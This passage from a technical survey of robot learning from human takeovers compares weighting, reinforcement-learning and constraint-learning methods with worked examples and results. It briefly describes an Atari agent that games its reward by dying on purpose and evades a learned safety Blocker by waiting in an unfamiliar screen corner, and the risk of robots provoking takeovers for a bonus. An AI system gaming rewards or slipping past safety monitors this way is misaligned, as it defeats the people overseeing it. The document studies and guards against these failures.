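A useful sequence has the weight 1 + 0.5 tanh(20Δp), where Δp is how far it advances the task on a progress scale from 0 to 1. A sequence that advances the task by 0.05 gets a weight of 1.38, and one that advances it by 0.01 gets 1.10. A failed attempt can also contribute if part of it resembles a moment from which another attempt succeeded.

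On one assembly task, agent steps before a takeover received 42% of the average weight of normal steps. This supports Sirius's view that these steps are worse, but also suggests that giving them zero weight discards some useful steps.

Li, Yang and colleagues compared four weighting schemes on four precise tasks with a real arm:

- Equal weights for all steps, including the agent's mistakes.
- Weights from estimated action values, which can favour harmful actions when the estimates are wrong.
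- Weights from a learned model of progress, which can miss small errors of contact or alignment.
- GR-BC's weights, which had the highest final success rate on all four tasks.

On inserting a graphics card, they also tried equal weights and GR-BC with three different pretrained robot models. The success rates after each round were:

| Robot model | Equal weights, rounds 1, 2, 3 | GR-BC, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
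|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 8%, 17%, 63% | 14%, 67%, 92% |
| SmolVLA | 8%, 8%, 14% | 10%, 12%, 35% |
| π0.5 | 12%, 18%, 55% | 14%, 69%, 93% |

Weighting made a large difference here, but the comparison includes neither IWR nor Sirius, so it doesn't show how much GR-BC improves on their simpler rules. GR-BC also requires labels for which attempts succeeded, and the shortest route to success may not be the safest.

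### When the agent's own steps help

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether to clone the agent's steps at all. In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold a box and hang up a jacket. After two rounds, policies trained on complete corrected attempts averaged 79.8% of the possible task progress, compared with 69.8% for policies trained only on the corrections from the same attempts. Both used uniform sampling and the same human demonstrations.

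By contrast, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Mulligan* that adding the robot's own successful attempts to the cloning data lowered the success rate, so they clone only human actions.

The difference may come from how the demonstrations were collected. In *Pixel-UMI*, people performed the tasks themselves, wearing sensors on their hands and head, so the recordings contained no robot commands or contact forces. The robot's own steps supplied this missing information. In *Mulligan*, people demonstrated by controlling the robot directly, so the robot's own attempts had less to add.

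In a simulated task, *RaC* (2025) found that policies improved faster with more data if each episode ended when the takeover did than if the robot then resumed control. A robot that resumes control continues from a state that the person helped it reach, and that it might rarely reach alone.

Corrections can also teach a policy to make recovery movements it doesn't need. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, policies cloned from corrections made after mistakes performed 214 unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful episodes, compared with 21 when people had stepped in before the mistakes. A policy trained on many examples of people backing away from a slot may learn to back away even when the peg is aligned.

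### Adding reinforcement learning to cloning

Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, combine weighted cloning with a Q-function. The policy maximises

αQ(s, π(s)) − w ‖π(s) − a‖²

where a is the recorded action. The weight w is 1 for human actions and β for agent actions, and α here sets the influence of the Q-values. With β = 0.1, the policy copies the agent's past actions only weakly, which keeps it from changing too abruptly.

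Like SAILR, ReIL ends the value calculation at the takeover, so the agent gets no credit for being rescued. The reward at that point must be lower than the value of receiving the worst ordinary reward forever. Parnichkun and colleagues gave a real wheeled robot 1 point per step, 40 for finishing and 0 at a takeover. With their discount factor of 0.95, driving around forever is worth 20 points, so finishing is always worth more.

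In a simple simulated balancing task, reinforcement learning added little. ReIL and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 20 runs, with about 271 and 252 steps of supervision. Reinforcement learning alone needed 979 steps and succeeded in three of four runs.

The benefit was clearer on the real robot. As HG-DAgger received more corrections for avoiding obstacles, the robot swerved more, because it learned how to recover from bad positions but not how to avoid them. A version of ReIL without the Q-function took longer and longer to finish, apparently because it copied the agent's own poor steps. When trained on the same recorded data, ReIL needed 0.27 steps of human control per episode and HG-DAgger needed 1.00. ReIL's steering also changed about a third as much from step to step. Parnichkun and colleagues suspect that IWR would also deteriorate, but they did not test it. The experiment had only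 one or two runs of 100 episodes each, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### Half old data, half new data

RLPD, the algorithm behind RLIF's best results, relies on the Q-function alone and has no cloning term. Ball, Smith and colleagues built it by making a few changes to Soft Actor-Critic (*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, 2023).

RLPD draws half of each batch from prior data, such as demonstrations, and half from the agent's new experience. As in IWR and PVP, each step in the smaller dataset is sampled more often. But in RLPD the proportions determine which values the algorithm updates most often, not which actions the policy copies. Even a poor demonstration can be useful, because it shows where poor actions lead.

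RLPD also makes many updates per step of experience, so that rewards spread quickly through the stored data. Because this can cause overfitting, RLPD trains ten Q-functions, called critics, in parallel. The target for each update uses the estimate of one randomly chosen critic or the lower estimate of two, and the policy maximises the average of all ten.

Finally, layer normalisation rescales the signals inside each critic. For a critic whose last layer has weights w, this ensures that

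|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

even for actions that nobody has tried. This guards against the runaway values that off-policy learning with neural networks can produce.

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 21 simulated tasks, ten times each, and it matched or beat the best earlier methods. When they reduced the prior data for three robot-hand tasks to 22 human demonstrations, RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three. The exact proportion of prior to new data mattered less. An even split was the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance, but using only prior data did not work.

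*SERL* (2024) brought RLPD to real robots in a software package, and HIL-SERL added human takeovers.

### What a Q-function adds and what it needs

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for inserting a peg, with a discount factor of 0.9. The data contain three attempts from the same position:

| Attempt | Result | Value of its first action |
|---|---|---|
| The person moves left, hesitates and inserts the peg | Success on step 8 | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 |
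| The agent tilts the peg and slides it in | Success on step 4 | 0.9³ = 0.73 |
| The agent pushes straight down | The peg jams and the attempt fails | 0 |

IWR would copy all three actions, with the most weight on the person's slow correction. A policy that maximises the Q-value would tilt the peg, which works better than the person's correction, and would avoid pushing straight down. Cloning can give a bad action zero weight, but it can't use the action as evidence of what to avoid.

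To do this, the Q-function needs a reward that reliably identifies success, and failures to learn from. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues tried the value-learning method IQL on the recordings from Sirius. It did worse than Sirius, even with extra rewards for corrections and penalties for the steps before them. They suspect the data were the problem, because every attempt had eventually succeeded with human help.

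Such rescues also distort the Q-values. In their PACT experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues compared HIL-SERL's Q-values for the bad stretches before takeovers with the returns that followed. The Q-values were too high on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11 on average. PACT's correction made them too low, by 0.04 to 0.15, although its policies succeeded more often.

Reinforcement learning can also fail completely when the task varies more. Ankile and colleagues trained a simulated arm to fit a square nut onto a peg. When the nut always started within a small area, RLPD succeeded in 84% of attempts and HIL-SERL in 94%. When it could start anywhere in a much larger area, RLPD succeeded in 0% and HIL-SERL in 2%.

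Ankile and colleagues train the policy and the critic on different data. The policy clones only human actions from successful episodes, while the critic learns from everything, including failures. When the robot runs, the policy proposes several movements, and the robot carries out the one the critic rates highest. The critic can reject a bad proposal, but it can't push the policy towards movements unlike anything a person has shown it.

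They also change which data people collect. Each new round includes starting positions where the robot has failed and others that it has rarely tried. After a serious mistake, the operator corrects the robot, then resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task from the start, so the policy also learns how to avoid the mistake.

On three real tasks, the full system's final success rate was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger's. This is strong evidence for the full system, since the evaluation covered 2,550 episodes and the evaluators did not know which policy they were testing. But the gain can't be credited to the Q-function alone, because the choice of starting positions also contributed.

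## Can takeovers show what is unsafe, so that it becomes a constraint?

A policy trained on takeovers learns to do one task in a way its supervisor accepts. If software could work out from the same takeovers what the supervisor considers unsafe, it could forbid those actions in every task, even after the supervisor has left.

A learned cost function c(s, a) goes further than EGPO's limit on how much the guardian drives, because it assigns a cost to any action in any state. EGPO's cost is 1 on every step under the guardian's control, so it has no meaning without a guardian. The learned function could assign a high cost to passing a cyclist with half a metre to spare, whether the car is delivering parcels or carrying a passenger.

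### Keeping the task and the limit apart

A learned cost can be used in the same kind of constrained decision problem as EGPO's. The agent still maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost within a limit d, but the cost now measures danger. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies the case where the reward is easy to write down but the cost is not. In driving, for example, travel time is easy to measure, but nobody can list every aggressive lane change and risky overtake in advance.

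The limit applies to the average across trips. If c(s, a) is 1 for a collision and there is no discounting, d = 0.01 allows an average of one collision per hundred trips. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a stricter form, in which c(s, a) must not rise above zero at any step.

### Fitting a cost by hand

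A simple model connects the unknown cost to the takeovers:

P(takeover | s, a) = σ( c(s, a) − b )

Here σ is the logistic function and b is the cost at which the chance of a takeover is one half. This chance rises smoothly with the cost, whereas with Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor it jumps at a threshold.

Suppose a car sets out to pass 60 cyclists, and the supervisor takes over on 30 of these passes. In this model, c − b is the natural logarithm of the odds of a takeover, so the costs follow directly from the counts:

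| Gap to the cyclist | Passes | Takeovers | Odds | c − b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 20 | 18 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 m | 20 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 m | 20 | 2 | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 2.2 |

Each extra half-metre lowers the cost by 2.2. The last column sets the cost of a 2-metre gap to zero, which makes b equal to 4.4. The model also covers gaps that never occurred, such as 0.75 metres, where the cost is 5.5 and the chance of a takeover is 75%. An engineer could forbid any pass with a cost above 3.3, which means staying at least 1.25 metres away.

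The fit needs the passes without a takeover as well. Two takeovers at 1.5 metres mean something different after 20 passes than after two.

### A blocker trained on human interventions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a neural network called the Blocker to imitate a person's decisions to intervene. For about four and a half hours, the person watched an agent learn an Atari game and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The software sent a safe action to the game instead and penalized the agent. It also stored each state and action, with a label for whether the person had blocked the action. The Blocker learned to predict these labels and then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

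Missing a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold to catch as many catastrophes as possible, even though this causes some false alarms. They also chose catastrophes that an agent can still avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not die on the first level.

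Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker supervising, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero.

In Road Runner, a player can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, but failed when the agent started going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker probably missed these deaths because the corner looks different from the rest of the screen. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

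An agent that maximises reward under any learned constraint will tend to find rewarding states where the estimated cost is too low.

Saunders and colleagues also tested a large penalty without any blocking. The penalty greatly reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was and had to re-enter it to relearn. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten. A learned cost therefore protects better when it blocks actions than when it only lowers the reward.

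The method needs a lot of human time if catastrophes are rare. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 of them:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Learning what is unsafe therefore takes longer the safer the agent already is.

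The Blocker also stays fixed while the agent keeps changing. *UniIntervene++* instead keeps training its learned supervisor alongside the policy. The supervisor decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as backup.

### Takeovers as inequalities

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, separate acceptable from unacceptable driving without estimating any probabilities. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), gives each action a score Q(s, a), and the car chooses the action with the lowest score. Unlike an ordinary Q-value, the score does not predict future reward, and EIL does not use TD learning. The score only has to satisfy three kinds of inequality, where B is a fixed threshold:

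| Kind of step | Requirement | Loss when the requirement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent driving well before a takeover | Q(s, a) ≤ B | Q(s, a) − B |
| Last stretch before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | B − Q(s, a) |
| Correction | Q(s, a_human) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a′), added up over all a′ |

Suppose B is 0 and the car is heading for a parked lorry. Staying in lane scores 0.4 at 60 metres, where the person let the car continue, and −0.3 at 15 metres, just before the takeover. The losses are 0.4 and 0.3. Training lowers the first score and raises the second until the boundary lies between the two positions.

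Spencer and colleagues tested EIL with a human supervisor on a one-tenth-scale model car, which had to learn a sharp right turn. EIL needed 311 steps of human control before it stopped colliding, and HG-DAgger needed 223. A cloned policy still collided after 1,680 steps of demonstrations. However, HG-DAgger's car weaved, with a jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the person. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, while EIL had also learned from the smooth driving that the person didn't interrupt.

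In simulation, EIL worked best with a moderately strict supervisor. A supervisor who stepped in too early kept the car away from the boundary, and one who rarely stepped in gave it almost no information about where the boundary was.

EIL's score combines safety with route-following. The model car's score depended on both its distance to obstacles and its distance from the planned route. If the car were given a new route, a safe street could score as unacceptable because it lies off the old one.

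### Planning around predicted disengagements

In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a small wheeled robot drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. The person disengaged the automated driving when the robot hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to do either. The recordings covered 17.4 kilometres and included 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 9 metres.

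A neural network learned to predict the probability of a disengagement at each step of a planned sequence of steering commands, given the current camera image. The robot uses the network to compare thousands of sequences, chooses the one with the lowest sum of probabilities, carries out its first command and plans again. If going straight has probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 over three steps and bearing left has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the sums are 1.5 and 0.4, so the robot bears left. It can't avoid disengagements by standing still, because it controls only its heading.

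On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalks, LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 metres for a cloned policy and 2.0 metres for a reinforcement learning agent with a reward of −1 for each disengagement. RLIF uses a similar reward, but this result is weak evidence about RLIF because the agent learned from fixed recordings without practising on its own, and Kahn and colleagues could not reproduce the original algorithm exactly.

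After further training on recordings from another 1.3 kilometres, LaND's average on that same stretch rose from 101 to 218 metres.

LaND can also penalize departures from a desired heading, such as "turn left at the junction". In principle this separates the task from the danger, because the destination can change while the network stays the same. But the test sidewalks had no junctions, so the experiments never used this option.

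### Keeping the prediction out of the reward

WHIRL, a September 2026 method for training robot hands, predicts takeovers one step ahead. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep a cloned policy unchanged and use reinforcement learning to add small adjustments to its actions. The operator takes over by pressing a pedal, and the pedal's position labels every step.

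From these data, WHIRL trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow an action. It estimates the next state, the reward, the chance that the episode ends and the chance p of a takeover at the next step. The policy, or actor, then favours actions with a high value of

predicted reward − (chance of ending) − 0.4p − (uncertainty)

in addition to a high Q-value. The uncertainty term measures how much five versions of the model disagree about the next state.

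The Q-values never include p. Yin and colleagues considered subtracting p from the reward but decided against it, because p describes what one operator tended to do, which depends on habit and attention as well as danger. Subtracting it would change which policy is best and could make the robot too cautious.

Suppose the robot is 20 steps from a success worth 10, and a nervous operator took over in 40% of the states on the way there. With WHIRL's discount factor of 0.97, the success is currently worth 5.4. Subtracting 0.4 from the reward at each step adds up to a discounted loss of about 6.1, so the robot would do better if it never reached for the object. WHIRL avoids this because p affects only the choice between actions at the current step, so TD updates can't add it up over the whole approach.

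As Yin and colleagues say, this leaves the task reward unchanged. But the policy still maximises a sum of two objectives, so it may not be the best policy for the task alone. The effect should be small, because the world-model terms together have a weight of 0.4 next to the Q-value. Even a takeover predicted with certainty lowers an action's score by at most 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, compared with 10 for a success. WHIRL also sets no upper limit on predicted takeovers, so it discourages risky actions but does not forbid them.

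The tests used a robot hand with 16 joints, mounted on an arm, and 20 or 30 attempts per task without human help:

| Task | Cloned policy | RL without takeovers | RL with takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 67% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Pick up a LEGO object | 63% | 80% | 77% | 97% |
| Pick up and place | 43% | 63% | 60% | 90% |
| Pull open a drawer | 55% | 70% | 75% | 95% |
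| Open a drawer, fill it, close it | 35% | 65% | 60% | 85% |

Takeovers made almost no difference to success until the world model was added. At the end of training on the drawer task, humans controlled 1.8% of steps with WHIRL and 11.3% without the world model.

Yin and colleagues also trained a version that predicted takeovers but did not use the predictions to choose actions. Its takeover rate fell more slowly than WHIRL's, and the rate for a version without any world model fell more slowly still. They did not report success rates for the version that left its predictions unused, so it is unclear how much of the higher success comes from predicting takeovers rather than from the rest of the world model. Each result comes from one training run with one operator, who knew which method was running. The gains on the three picking tasks are statistically significant when tested one at a time,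 and those on the two drawer tasks fall just short of significance.

### What a takeover reveals about danger

All of these methods have an identifiability problem, because different explanations can fit the same takeovers equally well. In the cyclist example, the data determine only c − b. If a second supervisor takes over on half of the passes at 1.5 metres, that supervisor may be less tolerant, or the passes may have been more dangerous, perhaps because the road was wet. A constraint learned from the second supervisor would rule out passes that the first usually allowed.

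Inattention adds another unknown. If the person watches the road only a fraction w of the time, the model becomes

P(takeover | s, a) = w · σ( c(s, a) − b )

A takeover rate of 45% may come from an attentive person who finds the pass borderline, or from someone who objects to 90% of such passes but watches the road only half the time. In the second case, methods that treat the absence of a takeover as approval would underestimate the danger.

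Takeovers prompted by stalled progress, which Teegavarapu and colleagues found to be common, can distort a safety constraint. If a car waits behind a stopped bus until its supervisor loses patience and takes over, the software may learn that waiting is unsafe, and the constraint would then push the car to pass the bus.

Strict rules about when the supervisor takes over reduce the problem. Yin and colleagues' operator took over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object, and Kahn and colleagues' supervisor also had a short list of failures. The predictions in both cases are therefore closer to predictions of danger than those learned from an ordinary driver's takeovers would be. Saunders and colleagues suggest asking people to explain why an action is catastrophic, which takes more work.

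Emergency stops provide even less information, because nobody shows what the agent should have done. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a stop as evidence that the drive up to that point was better than the complete drive would have been. A stop therefore gives information only about the rest of that route. The paper proves that comparisons between different drives leave fewer possible reward functions than stops do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends stops only as a supplement to other feedback.

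Spencer and colleagues, however, prove that EIL can learn a nearly optimal policy from stops alone. The results are compatible because EIL only learns to keep the car within the acceptable region, and many different reward functions can share the same region. This ambiguity matters when the car gets a new task and has to choose between routes that nobody has judged.

### Labels given after the drive

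A person can also judge safety afterwards, from a recording. In Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an evaluator watches a recorded drive that the software has cut into segments, and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe moment. The software must then work out which moment was unsafe.

The obvious approach multiplies the probabilities that each step is safe. Over a long segment the product shrinks towards zero, even if each step is very probably safe: 0.99 to the power of 500 is 0.007. This makes training unstable, so RLSF simply gives every step the label of its segment. With enough data, the estimated probability that an action is safe approaches

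(appearances in safe segments) / (all appearances)

and RLSF sets its cost to 1 if this is below one half.

Suppose tailgating appears 30 times, always in unsafe segments. Its estimate is 0, so RLSF correctly gives it a cost of 1. Normal driving on a clear road appears 80 times in safe segments and 20 times in unsafe ones, so its estimate is 0.8 and its cost is 0. But joining a motorway, which drivers often do just before tailgating, might appear 20 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones. Its estimate is 0.4, so RLSF wrongly gives it a cost of 1.

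With correct labels and enough data, all errors are of this kind. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy which meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost, although it may be too cautious. Shorter segments reduce the error and one-step segments remove it, but both require more labels. To reduce labeling, RLSF collects labels only for drives with enough unfamiliar states.

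In 7 of 11 simulated tests, RLSF earned about 80% or more of the reward of an agent that knew the true cost. It kept violations low in most tests. But for the driving scenarios and the hardest obstacle tasks, it needed a label for every step. A script that knew the true cost produced all the labels, so the tests don't show how well RLSF would learn from imperfect human labels.

Someone judging a recording only has to decide whether the behavior was safe, so impatience is less likely to affect the label than in a takeover, and a slow reaction doesn't matter. But nobody intervenes to prevent accidents, so this approach suits simulators better than public roads.

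The two approaches also overlap, because the seconds before a takeover resemble an unsafe segment. A method that marks all of those seconds as bad can make RLSF's mistake with the motorway. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) also addresses how to assign blame to individual steps when safety labels are sparse. Chirra and colleagues cite an earlier method by Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) that learns constraints from human stop feedback.

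### When a constraint carries over to a new task

A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* to show why a robot can rarely learn such a rule from one task. They assume the reward is known and look for behaviour that would have earned more than the expert's. If the expert avoided such behaviour, it was probably forbidden. With only one task, however, the method may forbid everything the expert didn't do, so a robot that has only seen someone make toast might treat the sink as off limits.

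Demonstrations of several tasks reduce this problem, because together they show more of what is allowed. Recovering the exact constraint would still take an enormous amount of data. One of Kim and colleagues' sufficient conditions requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must prevent each policy from earning a higher reward. A small grid with 100 states and 4 actions would need 400 such policies. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for policies that are as safe as the expert, without requiring the exact constraint to be recovered.

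Takeovers have the advantage of directly marking some behaviour as bad, but they too cover only the states that the agent visited. A new task may lead to unlabelled states, and the software then has to predict whether they are safe. Road Runner shows what can happen if it treats an unfamiliar state as safe. WHIRL instead penalises uncertainty, which is more cautious but could keep a robot away from harmless places that it must reach for a new task.

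The inputs to the cost function also matter. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost function on a simple simulated robot, using measurements of the robot's surroundings but not of its own movement. This let them use the same cost function to train a four-legged robot without new labels. On one task, the four-legged robot broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained with the true cost, but it earned about a quarter less reward.

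Saunders and colleagues' Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In both cases a different agent did the same task, and LaND's robot did the same task on new sidewalks. These experiments therefore don't show whether a constraint learned from takeovers would still work under a new reward. Kim and colleagues varied the task in simulation and recovered constraints that a single task would hardly have revealed, but they learned them from expert demonstrations with known rewards, not from takeovers.

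## What if the human takes over late, for another reason or with poor skill?

A takeover starts when the person acts, which may be well after the robot's mistake. The person may also take over for a reason unrelated to any mistake, or control the robot badly at first. In all three cases, an algorithm can penalize or reward the wrong steps.

### The timeline of a takeover

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a peg and insert it into a hole. It receives ten commands a second.

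| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 s | The arm approaches the peg |
| 1–1.5 s | It grips the peg crookedly |
| 1.5–3 s | It carries the peg to the hole, while the person notices the angle and reaches for the controls |
| 3–4 s | The person takes over and at first pushes the wrong way |
| 4–6 s | The person straightens the peg and inserts it |

The crooked grip is the robot's only mistake. An ideal rule would blame that half-second, ignore the person's clumsy first second and praise the recovery. The methods from earlier sections label the steps as follows:

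| Method | Crooked grip | Carrying | Clumsy second | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Discarded | Copied | Copied |
| IWR | Copied | Copied | Copied with a high weight | Copied with a high weight |
| Sirius, two-second window | Ignored | Ignored | Copied with a high weight | Copied with a high weight |
| RLIF | Reward of 0 | Reward of −1 on the last step | Reward of 0 | Reward of 0 |
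| PVP | No label | No label | Value of +1 | Value of +1 |

Sirius leaves out the bad grip only because this person took exactly two seconds to take over. If the person had taken three seconds, the robot would have copied the bad grip.

RLIF blames the wrong step at first, but TD updates can carry about 85% of the penalty back to the grip.

With PVP, the same updates can give the mistake a high value. Once the robot has learned to do what the person did at 3 seconds, the crooked grip gets a value above 0.8, just as approaching the parked lorry got a high value in the earlier example. HACO's cosine cost helps with a different effect of delay, where the robot has already begun to correct itself by the time the person takes over.

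*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* gives the grip no credit for the final success, but it still trains the policy to copy the whole correction, including the clumsy second.

### Learning from late takeovers

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found late takeovers less useful overall than prompt ones, because they rarely show a robot how to avoid the mistake. They might still help by adding variety to the robot's training data.

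In their model, the person takes over when the errors of the last w steps add up to more than a threshold α:

c(s, a) summed over the last w steps > α

An attentive person has a low α and a distracted person a high one. The person roughly estimates how much error they tolerated, either after each takeover or at the end of data collection.

Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses these estimates to compare stretches of driving. If one stretch ended in a takeover at α = 3 and another passed without a takeover at α = 2, the first had a cost above 3 and the second a cost of at most 2, so the first was worse. If the thresholds were swapped, the first would have a cost above 2 and the second a cost of at most 3. Either could then be worse, so LfDI leaves such pairs out.

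A network learns from many comparisons how much cost to assign to each step. In the peg example, crooked grips occur mainly before takeovers, while carrying occurs both with and without them, so the network should assign most of the cost to the grip. The policy then learns to copy the person's actions and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, LfDI outperformed methods that ignore delays. Zhu and colleagues also saw real delays while collecting data, because the supervisor sometimes reacted too slowly and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

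However, LfDI assumes that everything the person does after taking over is optimal and has zero cost, so it would still copy the clumsy second. It also can't find a mistake made more than w steps before the takeover.

### When there is no single mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues found from two measurements that people step in when progress stalls. The value of the robot's action, relative to the best available one, was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. But the estimated value of the robot's situation levelled off or fell in the steps before a takeover.

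When, why and how well people take over matters for simulated supervisors as well as for credit assignment. A simulated supervisor that reacts only to the current state and action makes HG-DAgger look better than it does with real people, and one that takes over at random does the same for HIL-SERL.

Their own model makes a takeover likely when

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

where V is the estimated value of a state. The best fit to the human data was k = 9 and δ = −0.158, so the model reacts to a clear fall in value over nine steps, not to a mere standstill.

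The pattern may be partly due to the protocol participants were introduced to, in which they stepped in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. All three tasks also involved a robot arm at a table, whereas a driver who brakes for a pedestrian is more likely to be reacting to something sudden.

### Q-OIL's bonus for human actions

The same researchers' method, Q-OIL, doesn't try to find the mistake. It treats the correction as a hint about what to try, and adds a small bonus b to the reward on every step under human control. The obvious danger is that the robot learns to provoke takeovers to collect the bonus. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, whose training targets are

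task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy maximises the optimistic critic's values. Both critics' targets use the task critic for the next state, so the bonus raises the value of the human's action but can't spread to earlier steps.

In the peg example, the person is in control for 30 steps. With Q-OIL's bonus of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses add up to 0.65. A single critic could pass more than 0.5 of this back to the crooked grip, even though a successful insertion is worth only 1. With two critics, the grip gets none of the bonus, although it can still get credit for the insertion that the person rescued.

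In simulation, Q-OIL worked well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew. Q-OIL also copies human actions with a low weight of 0.1, because corrections are often poor and may follow a different plan. For example, the person may grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right.

Q-OIL did better than the other methods in the test with four people and two simulated tasks. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, its success rate was 10–50% higher than that of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained model that controls two arms:

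| Task | Measure | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Success | 0% | 50% |
| | Steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Success | 30% | 70% |
| | Steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The comparison is useful because the two versions differ only in the bonus and the second critic. But the success rates come from just 30 and 10 test episodes, apparently after one training run each.

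The bonus should matter less as takeovers become rarer, and Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that it leaves no lasting bias. Their argument holds only if training continues until human steps are a negligible share of the stored data. In the two-armed tasks, human steps still made up 18% and 11% of that data.

A clumsy step gets the same bonus as a skilful one, so Q-OIL relies on the task reward to tell them apart. This seems to work reasonably well. In tests with simulated supervisors of varying skill, Q-OIL's lead over other methods was largest when the supervisors were weakest.

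### Spreading a small penalty over several steps

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty where Q-OIL uses a bonus. Like WHIRL, it learns small adjustments to a fixed cloned policy. When a person takes over, it subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the robot's last step, 0.03 from the one before and 0.018 from the one before that. The penalty shrinks because earlier steps are less likely to be responsible for the takeover.

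Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the total penalty can't exceed about 0.2 points. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 2. Without the cap, an episode with many takeovers could receive a low total reward even if it ended well.

The penalty is too small to discourage provoked takeovers by itself. One takeover lowers the reward by about 0.1, while success is worth 12 points more than failure. A takeover therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than about one percentage point. There is no penalty from the third takeover onwards.

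Even so, removing the penalty hurt performance on an easy peg task. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without copying the person's corrections, it reached only 20%.

This experiment doesn't show whether spreading the penalty helps, because Iavorskaia and colleagues didn't test a single-step penalty or remove the cap. At seven commands a second, three steps cover 0.43 seconds, so in the peg example the whole penalty would fall on the carrying steps, and TD updates would have to propagate it back to the grip.

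Across five tasks, Res-HIL's final success rates ranged from 88% to 100%. HIL-SERL did nearly as well on two peg tasks but failed completely on two tasks that involved routing a cable around an obstacle. Res-HIL had an advantage on those two cable tasks because its fixed policy already succeeded in 46% and 70% of attempts. The operators in these tests followed a consistent rule for when to step in, so the results are weak evidence about late or arbitrary takeovers.

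### The clumsy first second

Taking over a humanoid robot is much harder than taking over a robot arm. In *ROVE* (2026), the operator wears a virtual reality headset and a motion-capture system. The software pauses the robot while the operator copies its pose, then links the operator's body and hand movements to the robot's. Even skilled operators often hesitate, pull a hand back or continue the failing movement before they make progress.

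ROVE therefore divides each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. It subtracts 1 point for every step, and 500 points when the robot fails an attempt or when the adaptation stage ends. Success ends the attempt with no further penalty.

In the peg example, the person succeeds 30 steps after taking over. If the 500-point penalty came at the onset, the start of the clumsy second would be worth about −30, because success follows quickly. With the penalty at the end of adaptation, that same moment is worth about −530, so the clumsy actions no longer look like part of a good recovery.

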